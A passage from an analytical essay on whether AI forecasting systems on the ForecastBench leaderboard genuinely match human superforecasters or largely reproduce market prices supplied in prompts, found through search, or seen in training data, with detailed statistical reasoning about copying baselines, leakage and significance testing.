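Karger and colleagues also gave the superforecasters nine days and, about halfway through, let them see one another's forecasts and reasoning and discuss the questions. The public had a one-hour survey. Both groups worked from the same question set, so the public presumably saw the price too. Seeing the same price might explain why the groups' Brier scores differed by 0.015 on market questions but by 0.035 on dataset questions. If both groups relied on the price, the gap in their scores would understate the gap in their skill. The smaller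 gap on market questions could also be a result of the provisional scoring or of the questions themselves.

ForecastBench has results for models both with and without the market price, but for humans only with it. Its data therefore can't show how a model and a superforecaster would compare if neither had seen what the crowd thought.

The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026, its first since 2024. It also told Dominus that it plans to retire the Baseline board, which would end ForecastBench's regular published ranking of models that don't receive the market price.

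## Do the leaderboard's forecasts resemble the market price?

ForecastBench has no runs of the outside systems behind the 2026 parity claims without the market price. But it publishes their forecasts, so anyone can check how closely a system followed the price and whether it was more accurate than the price.

### GPT-4.5 and the supplied price

In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench's Tournament board was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with an overall Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. It also beat every other model on market questions, which was surprising because it dated from February and several newer models had since joined the benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5 did so well on these questions because it stayed close to the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, matched them exactly on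 26 of 122 questions, and differed from them by a median of half a percentage point. The institute wrote that several models "simply copy" the price, which works because the markets are accurate.

Half of GPT-4.5's overall score was therefore close to the market's own score. The institute called the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters modest, but on market questions this was mostly a gap between the superforecasters and a ten-day-old market price.

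The correlation sounds damning, though a high correlation can arise without any copying. Suppose the true chances vary across questions with a standard deviation of 0.35, and the market and a model each miss them by independent random errors with a standard deviation of *e*. The correlation between the two sets of forecasts is then

0.35² / (0.35² + e²).

If the model and the market both typically miss by eight percentage points, the correlation between their forecasts is 0.95, even if neither had access to the other's forecasts. For a correlation of 0.994, both would have to miss by less than three points, which is hard to believe of a model that had no access to news.

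The exact matches are also hard to dismiss as coincidence when the market price was something like 37%, but they mean less when it was 1%. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%. On those questions, two forecasters can agree closely just because both think the outcome is nearly certain.

There is other evidence that GPT-4.5 copied the market price. The price was in its prompt, and the paired runs show that ForecastBench's own models move towards the price when they can see it. Copying is by far the best explanation for the resemblance.

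Other entries look similar, but we know less about them. Dominus examined 531 sets of forecasts in August 2026 and found that 77 had a correlation with the market price above 0.95. That isn't suspicious in itself, by the calculation above, but nine were above 0.99, which is suspicious. Among the top 30 entries, red-lizard was within half a point of a market price on 67% of questions and blue-turtle on 58%, compared with about 50% for GPT-4.5, based on its median deviation. Four more of the top 30 were between 41% and 47%, which might largely reflect the nearly settled questions. These six entries all came from anonymous outside teams that haven't published their prompts.

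### The July 2026 announcement

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems on the Tournament board were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The top system came from Cassi AI, a company that builds forecasting systems, and the group also included entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

For each entry, the institute tested the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, if the two were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's, all well above the usual threshold of 0.05. But a small, real difference could easily produce a p-value of 0.15, so the case for equality is stronger for Cassi than for the others.

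Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute said no model had done before. According to a footnote, one anonymous entry also ranked above the superforecasters. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. The institute considered the market result significant because market questions often require judgment about novel, one-off events, while dataset questions favour anyone who can look up many figures quickly.

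If the worry is copying, though, the dataset result is better evidence, because those questions have no crowd forecast to copy. Every entrant receives a crowd forecast on market questions, so copying could most easily explain the market result, which is also the one that looks most like human judgment.

The dataset evidence had become fairly strong by July. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, which scores only dataset questions and lists new systems before they qualify for the main one. Three entries from a company called Torchcast led the preliminary board. Good Judgment had warned in April that early results on this board could fade. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in March, but three of them had slipped below by mid-April. Good Judgment also pointed out that developers now know the question templates and data sources,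 which the superforecasters saw for the first time in 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute attached several caveats to its claim, but none of them mentioned copying. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relied on an extrapolation that "grows less reliable over time". The rankings could change as more questions resolved. Many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, and the institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better.

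### Cassi's use of the price

Cassi's system openly uses the market price. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, described its method in January 2026. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and discards whatever is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a single number. On questions from forecasting platforms, a further step called crowd adjustment compares this number with the market price. If the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and changes it if necessary.

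Unlike GPT-4.5, the system makes a forecast first and reviews it only when the market price suggests that something may be wrong. If it forecasts 30% and the market price is 70%, the reviewer might find that the forecast missed yesterday's court ruling, or it might just average the two numbers. Either would improve the score on average if the market price is usually more accurate than the first forecast.

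According to Bastani and colleagues, crowd adjustment improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. The superforecasters were then ahead by 0.017, so without the adjustment the gap would have been about 0.027. The 0.01 seems to refer to the overall score. If so, the score on market questions alone improved by nearly 0.02, because the adjustment doesn't affect the dataset questions, which make up the other half.

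The July announcement says that the architecture "remains similar", with refinements to how the system gathers and combines information. It doesn't say whether the system still uses crowd adjustment. Even without that step, the system might find prices when it searches, so the 0.01 is probably a low estimate of what human forecasts contributed in January.

### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, which had an obvious commercial interest, replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*. It complained that the announcement ignored the earlier finding about GPT-4.5. It also said that whether the leading systems were forecasting independently or "aggregating market prices with extra steps" remained "entirely unexplored".

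That was slightly unfair, because the January description of Cassi's method shows that its system has used the market price. But Good Judgment was right that nobody has published how the July version would score without it. Good Judgment also cited a Financial Times test in which an AI system only equalled the market on interest-rate decisions and reported relying on market trackers.

Its other main objection was that the human forecasts used for comparison had not been updated. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024, and every AI system since has been compared with those. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* quotes the institute confirming that newer models and the superforecasters have not forecast any of the same questions.

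An old human baseline doesn't necessarily favour AI forecasters. On market questions, ForecastBench measures each side against the market's error on the questions that side answered, so Cassi gains no advantage if its questions were easier. The comparison assumes that beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. If markets became more accurate over that period, the comparison favours the superforecasters, and if they became less accurate, it favours Cassi.

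Good Judgment also argued that the 2024 exercise understated its forecasters' ability, because they normally work in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives. This seems mostly fair, though they did discuss one another's forecasts partway through. Good Judgment understood that about eight people forecast each question, while even its most basic commissions use at least 16. A median of 16 good forecasters would probably be somewhat more accurate than a median of eight. These differences are a reason to doubt that AI systems have matched superforecasters at their best, but they don't show whether the systems copied.

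One of its supporting points was that Metaculus's professional forecasters had led the bots in every quarterly contest "by a large margin". This was out of date, because their lead was already no longer statistically significant in the spring. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller lead in the summer contest, of 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points a year earlier.

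The new superforecaster round planned for autumn 2026 would settle some of this, but no results appear to have come out by early December. In mid-November, Alexander (2026) still linked to the July post when he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". The institute also doesn't seem to have answered Good Judgment publicly on copying. It did explain its scoring to Dominus, saying that because entrants on the Tournament board have tools, it thinks the right standard for them is the market price on the day their forecasts are due. That reasoning more or less assumes that entrants can look up the price.

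### What a copier would score

The obvious standard for these systems is the copying baseline, the score they would get by submitting the market price unchanged. ForecastBench's leaderboard doesn't show this score, but Dominus worked it out from the scoring code.

Because ForecastBench scores market questions relative to the due-date price, someone who submitted exactly that price would get zero on every question, however hard the questions were. With the market's average squared error added back (0.076935 on 11 August 2026), the copier's Brier Index would be

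(1 − √0.076935) × 100 = 72.26.

The price in the prompt, however, is the freeze value, which is ten days older and less accurate. Across 3,175 resolved questions for which both prices are known, the due-date price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the freeze value 0.0843. The difference, before rounding, is 0.007594. A forecaster who copied the supplied price would therefore score

(1 − √(0.076935 + 0.007594)) × 100 = 70.93.

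The table shows how other leaderboard entries scored on market questions at the time. The middle column gives each entry's Brier score relative to that of the due-date price, so a negative number means the entry did better than the market.

| Forecaster | Compared with due-date price | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi (May 2026 entry) | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
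| Copy of the due-date price | 0 | 72.26 |
| Copy of the supplied price | +0.0076 | 70.93 |
| ForecastBench's own models, given the price (median) | +0.025 | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own models, not given the price (median) | +0.158 | 51.5 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a copy of the supplied price. Another 35 beat that copy but scored no better than the due-date price, and the remaining 34 beat both.

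Dominus prefers 70.93 as the standard and says a forecaster that copies prices could not reach 72.26, because no forecaster was shown the due-date price. That is true of a model that has only its prompt, but a system with a search engine might look up the current price. The Forecasting Research Institute had pointed this out in a footnote about GPT-4.5, and Good Judgment suspected that some entrants were already doing it. The safer standard for search systems is therefore 72.26. Cassi scores 4.3 points above it, and the superforecasters score 3.3 points above it.

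These baselines change daily as questions resolve, so old leaderboard figures are misleading. In April, Good Judgment reported that the superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6 because harder questions had resolved, raising the market's average error by 37%. This lowered everyone's index, including that of the copying baseline, which was 76.31 in April. The superforecasters hadn't become worse, since their forecasts were two years old and their score relative to the market was still −0.0173.

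It doesn't explain why Cassi overtook them, because ForecastBench adds the same number to every forecaster's score, which doesn't change their order. In April, the nearest AI system scored half a point below a copy of the due-date price. In August, Cassi's newer entry scored well above such a copy, so either something had improved by more than luck in the choice of questions would easily explain, or the system had made much better use of the price.

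The January figures suggest that the price mattered to this result. On market questions, Cassi led the superforecasters, who also had the price, by only 0.0047 Brier points. Crowd adjustment had improved an earlier system's score by nearly 0.01, or perhaps nearly 0.02 on market questions alone. If it helped Cassi even half as much, Cassi would have lost most or all of its lead without it.

### 527 forecasters against the market

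A forecaster can beat the market by luck on a limited set of questions. To see which entries had really done better, Dominus took the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, randomly resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times, and recorded how much the entry's average score relative to the due-date price varied.

With so many entries, a few will look good by chance. A forecaster with no real advantage over the market has a 2.5% chance of getting a 95% confidence interval that lies entirely on the side of zero that favors it. On this test, 437 entries were significantly worse than the market, which leaves 90 that might have been equal to it. If all 90 were exactly equal, we would expect about two to look significantly better, and two entries did, Cassi's May entry and the superforecaster median.

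Dominus then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets the threshold for significance so that no more than about 5% of the positive findings should be false. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. (The first number is slightly above 437 probably because the procedure tests one direction at a time, which makes its threshold looser when most entries fail.)

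"None significantly better" is a weaker finding than it sounds, because the test couldn't have identified a lone winner, however good it was. If only one of the 527 forecasters could really beat the market, it would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to count as significant, and the smallest p-value that 2,000 resamples can produce is 0.0005. The test was therefore much better suited to showing that most entries lose to the market than to finding a rare one that wins. More resampling wouldn't have made Cassi's result significant, though, since its p-value was 0.004.

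Dominus describes the 442 losing entries as having done worse than the price they were given, but the test compared them with the due-date price, which was ten days more recent. An entry that copied the supplied price exactly would be 0.0076 behind the due-date price on average, and with enough questions it would count as significantly worse. Some of the 442 may therefore have lost to the market because they copied the older price.

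Without the correction, Cassi's advantage over the due-date price was 0.0220, with a 95% interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. The superforecasters' advantage was 0.0173, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Dominus argues that it is fair to consider these two results uncorrected because the institute had singled out Cassi, and Good Judgment had singled out the superforecasters, weeks earlier.

This is convincing for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's main human comparison from the start, but less so for Cassi. The institute named Cassi because it topped the leaderboard, and the August test presumably used many of the same resolved questions. Testing the leader on the results that made it the leader doesn't rule out luck. If 90 independent forecasters were all exactly as good as the market, the probability that at least one would do as well as Cassi did would be 30% (1 − 0.996⁹⁰).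 The entries answered many of the same questions, so the true figure is probably lower, but it isn't negligible.

The superforecasters' result is weak in a different way, because it comes from only 57 questions. Those questions were also harder for the market than those in the pool as a whole. Dominus found that forecasters tend to do better against the market when it is uncertain, so the choice of questions could have inflated the superforecasters' advantage. But when Dominus reweighted the results to allow for the different mix of prices, the advantage barely changed, from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

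### Agreement without copying

Forecasts that resemble the market price may not be derived from it. Two people who read the same polls and know the same history should reach similar probabilities, and the better they both are at forecasting, the more similar those probabilities will be. If AI systems are becoming as good as the markets, their forecasts should move closer to the price even if they never see it. A rising correlation with the price is therefore expected both if the systems are using the price and if they are getting better at forecasting without it.

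We also can't determine from ForecastBench's data which price an entry might have used. A forecast near the due-date price could come from the freeze value in the prompt, from a live price that the system found, or from neither. Questions where the price moved sharply during the ten days are more informative, because a system that copied the price in its prompt would forecast the old price. But a system whose forecast was near the new price might have read either that price or the news that caused the change.

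A system with a low match rate could still be relying on the price. A program that turned every 70% into 76% and every 30% into 24% would almost never match the price to within half a point, yet all of its information would come from the market. Blending has a similar effect. If a system's own forecast was 20 points from the price and it then put 80% of the weight on the price, its final forecast would be four points away, still too far to count as a match.

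### What beating the price rules out

Accuracy is more useful here than resemblance, because a forecaster that copies the market price exactly can't be more accurate than the price. If a forecaster really is more accurate, its forecasts must have differed from the price, and the size of its advantage gives some idea of how much.

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who always reported the right probability would beat the market by the average squared distance between their forecasts and the market price. Cassi's advantage of 0.0220 would then imply a root-mean-square distance of about 15 percentage points, since √0.0220 ≈ 0.148, and the superforecasters' 0.0173 would imply about 13. A forecaster who moved only halfway from the price towards the right probability could get Cassi's advantage with departures of about nine points.

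All of these gaps are far larger than GPT-4.5's half a point. They needn't be spread evenly across questions, because squaring gives large gaps most of the weight. A system could match the price on nine questions in ten and get the whole 0.0220 from departures of around 47 points on the rest. Its forecasts would look copied on most questions, but it would still have to identify the occasional question on which the market was badly wrong.

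So if Cassi's advantage isn't luck, its system was doing more than copying the price in its prompt or looking up the current one. Good Judgment's phrase about aggregating prices "with extra steps" could still be accurate, because some extra steps involve little forecasting. If a platform's prices are consistently too cautious, a program can beat them by moving every forecast closer to 0% or 100%. A system might also replace one platform's price with a better one from another. Some ForecastBench questions come from Manifold, where people bet play money, and the same event may be trading for large sums on Polymarket. A system that submitted Polymarket's price would then beat the copying baseline without making a forecast of its own.

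A more favorable explanation is that the system found information the market had missed, or weighed information better, and used the price to catch its own worst errors. That would be a real contribution, and Cassi's published method fits this explanation reasonably well. But it would not show how accurate the system is on its own. A forecaster much weaker than a crowd can improve slightly on the crowd's forecasts by blending them with its own, so Cassi could have beaten the copying baseline whether its unaided forecasts are better than the superforecasters' or a good deal worse.

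## Human forecasts in search results

Leaving the market price out of a prompt does little good if the system can look it up. Most leading systems search the web before they forecast, and the web has many human forecasts on prominent questions.

### One decision, many prices

The most obvious place for a search agent to find a human forecast is the question's own page on Polymarket or Metaculus, but other sites usually have forecasts too. Interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve are a good example, because so many people bet on them. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* compared Polymarket with superforecasters on the same 25 central bank decisions. Kalshi also has markets on the Fed, and customers of the broker Interactive Brokers can bet on it through ForecastTrader.

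News stories repeat these numbers. Before the Fed's January 2026 meeting, Fortune (2026) reported that 99% of traders on Kalshi predicted no change in rates and 1% predicted a quarter-point cut. The 99% was presumably a contract price of about 99 cents, not a share of traders, but a model that read the sentence would still get the market's probability. *Forecast Participants Are Siding with Fed Doves in 2026* (Torres, 2025), a commentary for Interactive Brokers, gave a 44% chance that the Fed's rate would be above 2.875% in December 2026. A filter that looked for the names of the best-known platforms would miss this commentary.

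Other pages contain a less familiar kind of crowd forecast. FedWatch, a free tool from the exchange operator CME, converts the prices of interest-rate futures into probabilities. Each contract's price is 100 minus the average rate that traders expect over a given month. If the rate is 3.60% and the contract for the month after a meeting trades at 96.45, traders expect an average of 3.55%. That expected drop of 0.05 percentage points is a fifth of a quarter-point cut, which implies about a 20% chance of a cut that size if the only alternative is no change.

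This figure is a human forecast of what the system is trying to predict, though an economist would think it careless to ignore it.

Newspapers also report expert forecasts. The Financial Times has been "continuously tracking" how superforecasters compare with the futures market on Fed decisions, according to an extract in Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*. An agent that searches for futures market forecasts may therefore also find the superforecasters' forecasts.

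Forecasters also explain their reasoning in the comments below a question. A comment such as "I'm at 35% because the committee is split" reveals the commenter's forecast even if the platform hides the combined one. A comment that gives only reasons is harder to classify, because it conveys human judgment in the same way a newspaper column does. Excluding both kinds of text would leave very little to search.

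The simplest defence is to block the web address of the platform that supplied the question. This achieves little for a Fed decision, because other sources also publish forecasts of it. If there are five such sources in total and each has an independent 20% chance of turning up in an agent's searches, the agent will find at least one 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Blocking one source reduces this only to 59% (1 − 0.8⁴).

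Blocking should work better for obscure questions. A Manifold market that interests a few hobbyists may have no equivalent on other sites, and journalists are unlikely to quote it. Agents are therefore most likely to find human forecasts for the questions that attract the most attention, which is also where copying the crowd probably helps most.

Some developers restrict their systems' searches to news. Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025), at the investment firm Bridgewater, describe the AIA Forecaster, whose agents search "high-quality news sources". This should exclude the platforms' own pages, but presumably not the Fortune story.

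Live tests don't filter out current prices. The organisers could ban systems from using them, but outside teams on ForecastBench run their own systems, so the organisers would have to trust those teams to comply.

### What two early studies checked

Hsieh and colleagues considered this problem in 2024. Their agents searched Google for pages from before 15 April of that year. The researchers write that prediction market data "was never scraped via Google search" and conclude that the agents' forecasts had "no human crowd influence".

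In the main text, they don't explain how they checked. They may have searched their logs for Manifold's web address or for any mention of odds, or they may have read a few transcripts. A search for Manifold's address would have missed Polymarket's price and a bookmaker's odds for the same event.

The number of searches they examined also matters. If they looked at 50 and found no prices, the true share of searches that return prices could still be as high as 6%, because at that rate 50 searches would turn up no prices about one time in 20. If they looked at 201, one for each question, the limit would be about 1.5%.

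Their claim may well be right. Google's service gave the agents links, titles and short extracts, so they wouldn't have seen odds quoted further down a page. The questions came from Manifold, and journalists probably seldom quote its play-money prices. But the result may not apply to other systems. When Tao and colleagues searched for Polymarket and Kalshi questions in 2026, 6.5% of the results contained the question's own price. If those results were spread evenly across questions, an agent that read ten search results would have about a 49% chance of seeing the price. The chance would be lower if most of them came from searches on a few heavily reported questions.

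Halawi and colleagues searched NewsCatcher and Google News, which had returned the most relevant results of the five news services they tried, and restricted each search to a range of dates. If a question's background text linked to a web page, their software used the page only if it came from an approved news site and was published within that range. They ignored links in the comments, since people might have posted them after the question resolved. These rules were meant to keep out the answer, but they would also have kept out most platform pages and forecasters' comments.

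The paper doesn't describe any step for removing quoted odds, and the rest of the system would have tended to keep them. One model rated each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system dropped anything rated 3 or below. An article quoting the odds on the question would probably have rated highly. The same model then cut each article to 100 words, with instructions to keep any details that would help with the forecast, and few details would help more than the market price.

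Still, their system doesn't seem to have relied much on quoted odds. The researchers print several of its answers, four of them with the crowd forecast. On whether Kevin McCarthy would resign from the US House by the end of November 2023, the model answered 20% on the last day, when the crowd was at 1%. In the other three cases, it differed from the crowd by 20, 5 and 22 points.

Four chosen examples don't prove much, but the wider results are similar. The system rarely gave very low probabilities, and it did worse than the crowd on questions where the crowd was nearly certain. It could have avoided many of those losses if it had regularly seen market prices. News articles improved the standard GPT-4 model's score from 0.206 to 0.186, so any odds quoted in them can hardly have improved it by more than about 0.02. The crowd scored 0.149.

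This is fairly reassuring about one system from 2024, but it is little evidence about current agents, which can run many more searches and open whatever they find. News coverage of prediction markets has probably also grown since then.

### When the date filter fails

Both teams relied on date filters to keep out later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well such filters work. They had a model write 10 to 20 searches for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They ran these searches on Google, filtered for pages from before the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. They did the same with DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

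A language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each page alongside the correct answer and rated how much information from after the cutoff the page revealed, from 0 (nothing useful) to 4 (the answer itself). About a third of the pages contained something from after the cutoff. The table shows the percentage of questions with at least one page rated at or above each level.

| Worst leak found | Google | DuckDuckGo |
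|---|---|---|
| Weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major signal | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

One bad page out of 100 is enough to put a question in this table, so mistakes by the judging model could inflate the percentages. The researchers compared its ratings with human ratings on 134 pages. The model rated 46 pages as major leaks or worse, and the humans rated seven of those lower. It rated 23 pages as revealing the answer. The humans agreed on 18 and rated the other five as major leaks. The figures in the bottom row may therefore be somewhat high, but they are unlikely to come from harmless pages.

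The researchers next measured how much the leaks affected accuracy. They had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, each with at least one Google result that revealed the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only leak-free pages, about the same as the 0.244 it got with no pages. The score was 0.108 with only the pages rated 3 or 4 (the abstract gives 0.10).

That is a huge improvement, but it would be smaller in most backtests. The researchers chose questions whose answers had leaked, and in the leaky condition the model read about five leaky pages without the dozens of harmless ones that would normally surround them. If the gain were 0.134 on 41% of questions and zero on the rest, it would average about 0.055, which is still nearly twice the gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the crowd.

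All of this is evidence of outcome leakage, not human forecast leakage. El Lahib and colleagues did not count crowd forecasts separately. Their totals may include some, because they set each cutoff at the moment the question opened, so any Metaculus forecast for that question would count as later information. Under their scoring rules, a crowd forecast of 60% might be a weak hint and one of 97% a major signal.

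The reasons the filters failed also apply to prices. For a 2021 question about North Korean missiles, Google returned a 2017 database that had been updated with launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose list of related stories included a report of a launch in December 2023. A forecasting platform's page is like the database, because its address stays the same while its forecast changes every day. An old article with a box showing live odds would leak information in the same way as the 2016 article.

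A system that finds a later crowd forecast in its search results can beat the earlier crowd forecast it is compared with, because crowd forecasts tend to improve as a deadline approaches. In Halawi and colleagues' data, the crowd scored 0.162 on the first three forecast dates and 0.149 over all five (lower is better). They give the example of a basketball game between the Charlotte Hornets and the Detroit Pistons, which the Hornets didn't win. The crowd gave the Hornets a 46% chance a quarter of the way through the period when the question was open, and 34% near the end. A system that forecast at the earlier date but repeated the later forecast would have scored 0.114, against the crowd's 0.212.

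In a backtest, a system whose search results include later market prices would beat the earlier price on average just by copying them, without seeing an outcome. A system that beats the price in a live test can't have simply copied that price, but one that beats it in a backtest may have copied a later price, unless we know that none appeared in its search results.

More recent backtests should have less of this problem. On Google, the proportion of pages with later information fell from 46% for questions opened in 2021 to 27% for those opened in 2025, presumably because the newer pages had less time to change. Researchers can also save copies of web pages before a question resolves and let models search only those, as FutureSearch does. That can keep out later prices if the copies are old enough. But a copy saved on the forecast date will still include that day's price, so models could see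 it even in a backtest with perfect date control, as they could in a live test.

### A system that cited the market

The Financial Times test of July 2026 is more direct evidence that a system used human forecasts. Good Judgment describes it as a backtest on Fed decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls for the model's knowledge cutoff. The AI system did about as well as the market.

The system also gave written reasons for its forecasts. A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed FedWatch and Polymarket as anchors for its "outside view", the starting estimate a forecaster makes before considering the details of a case. In its reasons for its April 2026 forecast, it said it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". So the controls let the system see the market's forecasts of the Fed's decisions, even if they kept out the decisions themselves.

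It's less clear how much the system depended on those forecasts, because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its forecast. It doesn't seem to have copied the market exactly. Before the September meeting, its forecast of a cut dipped below 90% while the market was in the low 90s, and the two converged later. The Fed cut rates, so copying the market would have scored better while the two differed. A forecast of 88% would have had a Brier score of 0.0144, worse than the 0.0064 for a market price of 92%.

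The superforecasters forecast 100% and so scored zero. Good Judgment emphasizes this, but the differences are tiny. The Fed has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test can't have covered many more than a dozen decisions, and traders are often nearly certain of the result by the final week. Matching the market on such a test is weak evidence of skill even without the trackers.

Good Judgment also argues that a system anchored to the market will repeat the market's mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders became much more confident that the Fed was finished raising rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. According to Good Judgment, an anchored AI "structurally cannot" resist such an overreaction. This is too strong, since a system that gave the market half the weight would make only half the mistake, but the basic point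 is sound. Someone who consults an anchored system for a second opinion on the market would get a less independent opinion than they expected.

### What bot makers report

Some developers look for human forecasts deliberately. After its spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus asked the bots' makers how their systems worked, including whether the bots checked similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets. The tournament hides human forecasts on its own questions, so the bots that did this would have had to look for close variants.

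Among 41 bots that had forecast at least 100 questions, those that made such checks tended to score better. The correlation was 0.34 (p = 0.031), the second strongest of the 33 that Metaculus tested. The strongest was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast.

With 33 tests, we would expect one or two results this strong by chance, and the correlation wasn't significant after correction (q = 0.323). That q-value means roughly a third of the results at least this strong are likely to be false. Four results had a p-value below 0.05, so perhaps one is spurious, but we can't tell which.

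Even if the correlation is real, the market checks may not have caused the better scores. Bots whose makers had spent more hours on them also scored better (r = 0.32), as did bots that extracted text from web pages (r = 0.33). A developer who puts in more time probably adds more features of every kind. Successful bots are also overrepresented in the survey, because prize winners had to complete it to get their money. We can't tell from a yes answer how often a bot found a matching question or what it did with the number.

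No published study seems to have logged how often forecasting agents open prediction market pages, or how much their forecasts change afterwards. Tao and colleagues' 6.5% figure comes closest, but it measures what search services returned, and the researchers hid those results from the models. El Lahib and colleagues have released the addresses of the more than 73,000 pages they retrieved across the two search engines, so anyone could count how many came from forecasting platforms. That count wouldn't show what an agent chooses to read when it can search freely. The teams behind the leading ForecastBench entries could probably find out from their own logs, but they haven't published them.

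## Human forecasts in training data

A model may have seen human forecasts in its training text, even if the developer leaves the market price out of the prompt and switches off search. This kind of exposure is the hardest to check because outsiders can rarely inspect that text.

### Old questions in new tests

Paleka and colleagues cite a Manifold question that asked whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People began betting on it in May 2023. Suppose a benchmark had included the question in June 2024 and tested a model with a knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Outcome leakage would have been impossible because nobody knew the answer yet, but the model's training text could have contained nearly a year of the market's prices and comments.

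The model might have learned from these roughly what probability traders gave the event and why, along with useful base rates, such as how earlier AI systems had done on past Olympiad problems. Strictly, only the probability is a human forecast, though the comments may contain much of the work that went into it.

Old market prices are less accurate forecasts than current ones. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, took 208 Manifold questions that resolved between June 2024 and March 2026 and looked up their prices at the cutoffs of 15 language models. The prices from December 2023 had a Brier score of 0.232, only a little better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Those from September 2024 scored 0.204, and those from January 2025 scored 0.142. The improvement is partly artificial, since more of the questions had already resolved by the later dates. About a quarter of the markets had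 no bets by the earliest dates, so Douven used the creator's opening probability for those. Still, a model that remembered a price from a year before the outcome would probably gain much less than one that looked up the current price.

### Why cutoffs are weak protection

Developers publish knowledge cutoffs to warn users that a model's answers may be out of date, not as a guarantee for researchers. According to Paleka and colleagues, a cutoff may cover only the main body of training text, and user preference data collected later can add newer information. Some developers, such as Mistral, don't state a cutoff.

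Paleka and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model responded that it had no information about a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this may have been a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible November visit.

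The instructions a company adds to its chatbot can also contain recent facts. The instructions for Claude's website reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's stated cutoff.

Paleka and colleagues suggest allowing a few months' margin after the stated cutoff or, more strictly, using the model's release date, since most developers don't change a model's weights after releasing it. Either rule should work well against outcome leakage if researchers apply it to the date a question resolves. To exclude human forecasts, they would have to use the date the question opened. Halawi and colleagues did something close to this in 2024. All their test questions opened on or after 1 June 2023, which they took to be after their models' cutoffs, and they discarded any question that was open across that date. Even then, the training data can include human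 forecasts on a close variant of a question, such as an earlier market on the same event with a shorter deadline.

Other researchers use the weaker rule. Douven's "clean" set has 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, later than any of the models' cutoffs. Of these, 48 came from the main set of 208 markets. Only about 13 of those 208 had no bets before August 2025, the latest cutoff, so at least 35 of the 48 were already trading by then. The models could not have seen the outcomes in training, but the newest ones could have seen many earlier human forecasts.

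### Using the crowd as a teacher

The exposure described so far is accidental, but developers also use crowd forecasts on purpose, to train models or to choose between prompts. If those forecasts are for questions other than the ones in the test, the system can still have independent skill, just as a student who learned from an expert can work without one.

Halawi and colleagues used crowd forecasts to select the data for fine-tuning GPT-4. For each training question and date, they generated 16 draft forecasts by combining two sets of news articles, four prompts and two models. Of the 73,632 drafts, they kept the 13,253 that were more accurate than the crowd forecast and within 15 percentage points of it, then fine-tuned on the 6,000 most recent of these.

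If the crowd gave an event 60% and the event happened, the researchers would reject a draft forecast of 55% because it was less accurate than the crowd's, and one of 80% because it was too far from the crowd's. They would keep a draft of 70%, average it with the crowd's forecast and train the model to answer 65%. Every training target was within 7.5 points of the crowd's forecast but closer to the actual outcome, so the model learned from the outcomes as well as from the crowd.

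Fine-tuning improved the system's Brier score on the test questions only slightly, from 0.186 to 0.179. There is some evidence that it did more than teach the model to imitate people. A blend of the crowd's and the system's forecasts scored 0.148 before fine-tuning and 0.146 after. If the system had only become more like the crowd, its forecasts should have improved the blend less after fine-tuning than before. But the difference is about one standard error, so it may be noise.

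Metaculus tried a purer form of imitation. In June 2025, Wilson described a program that searched for better forecasting prompts. It began with 25 prompts, tested them on 112 open questions, and had a language model alter and combine the five best, repeating this until it had tried 100. Because nobody knew the outcomes, the program scored each forecast against the crowd's. For a crowd forecast *c* and a model forecast *p*, the score was

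100 × [c(log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c)(log₂(1 − p) + 1)].

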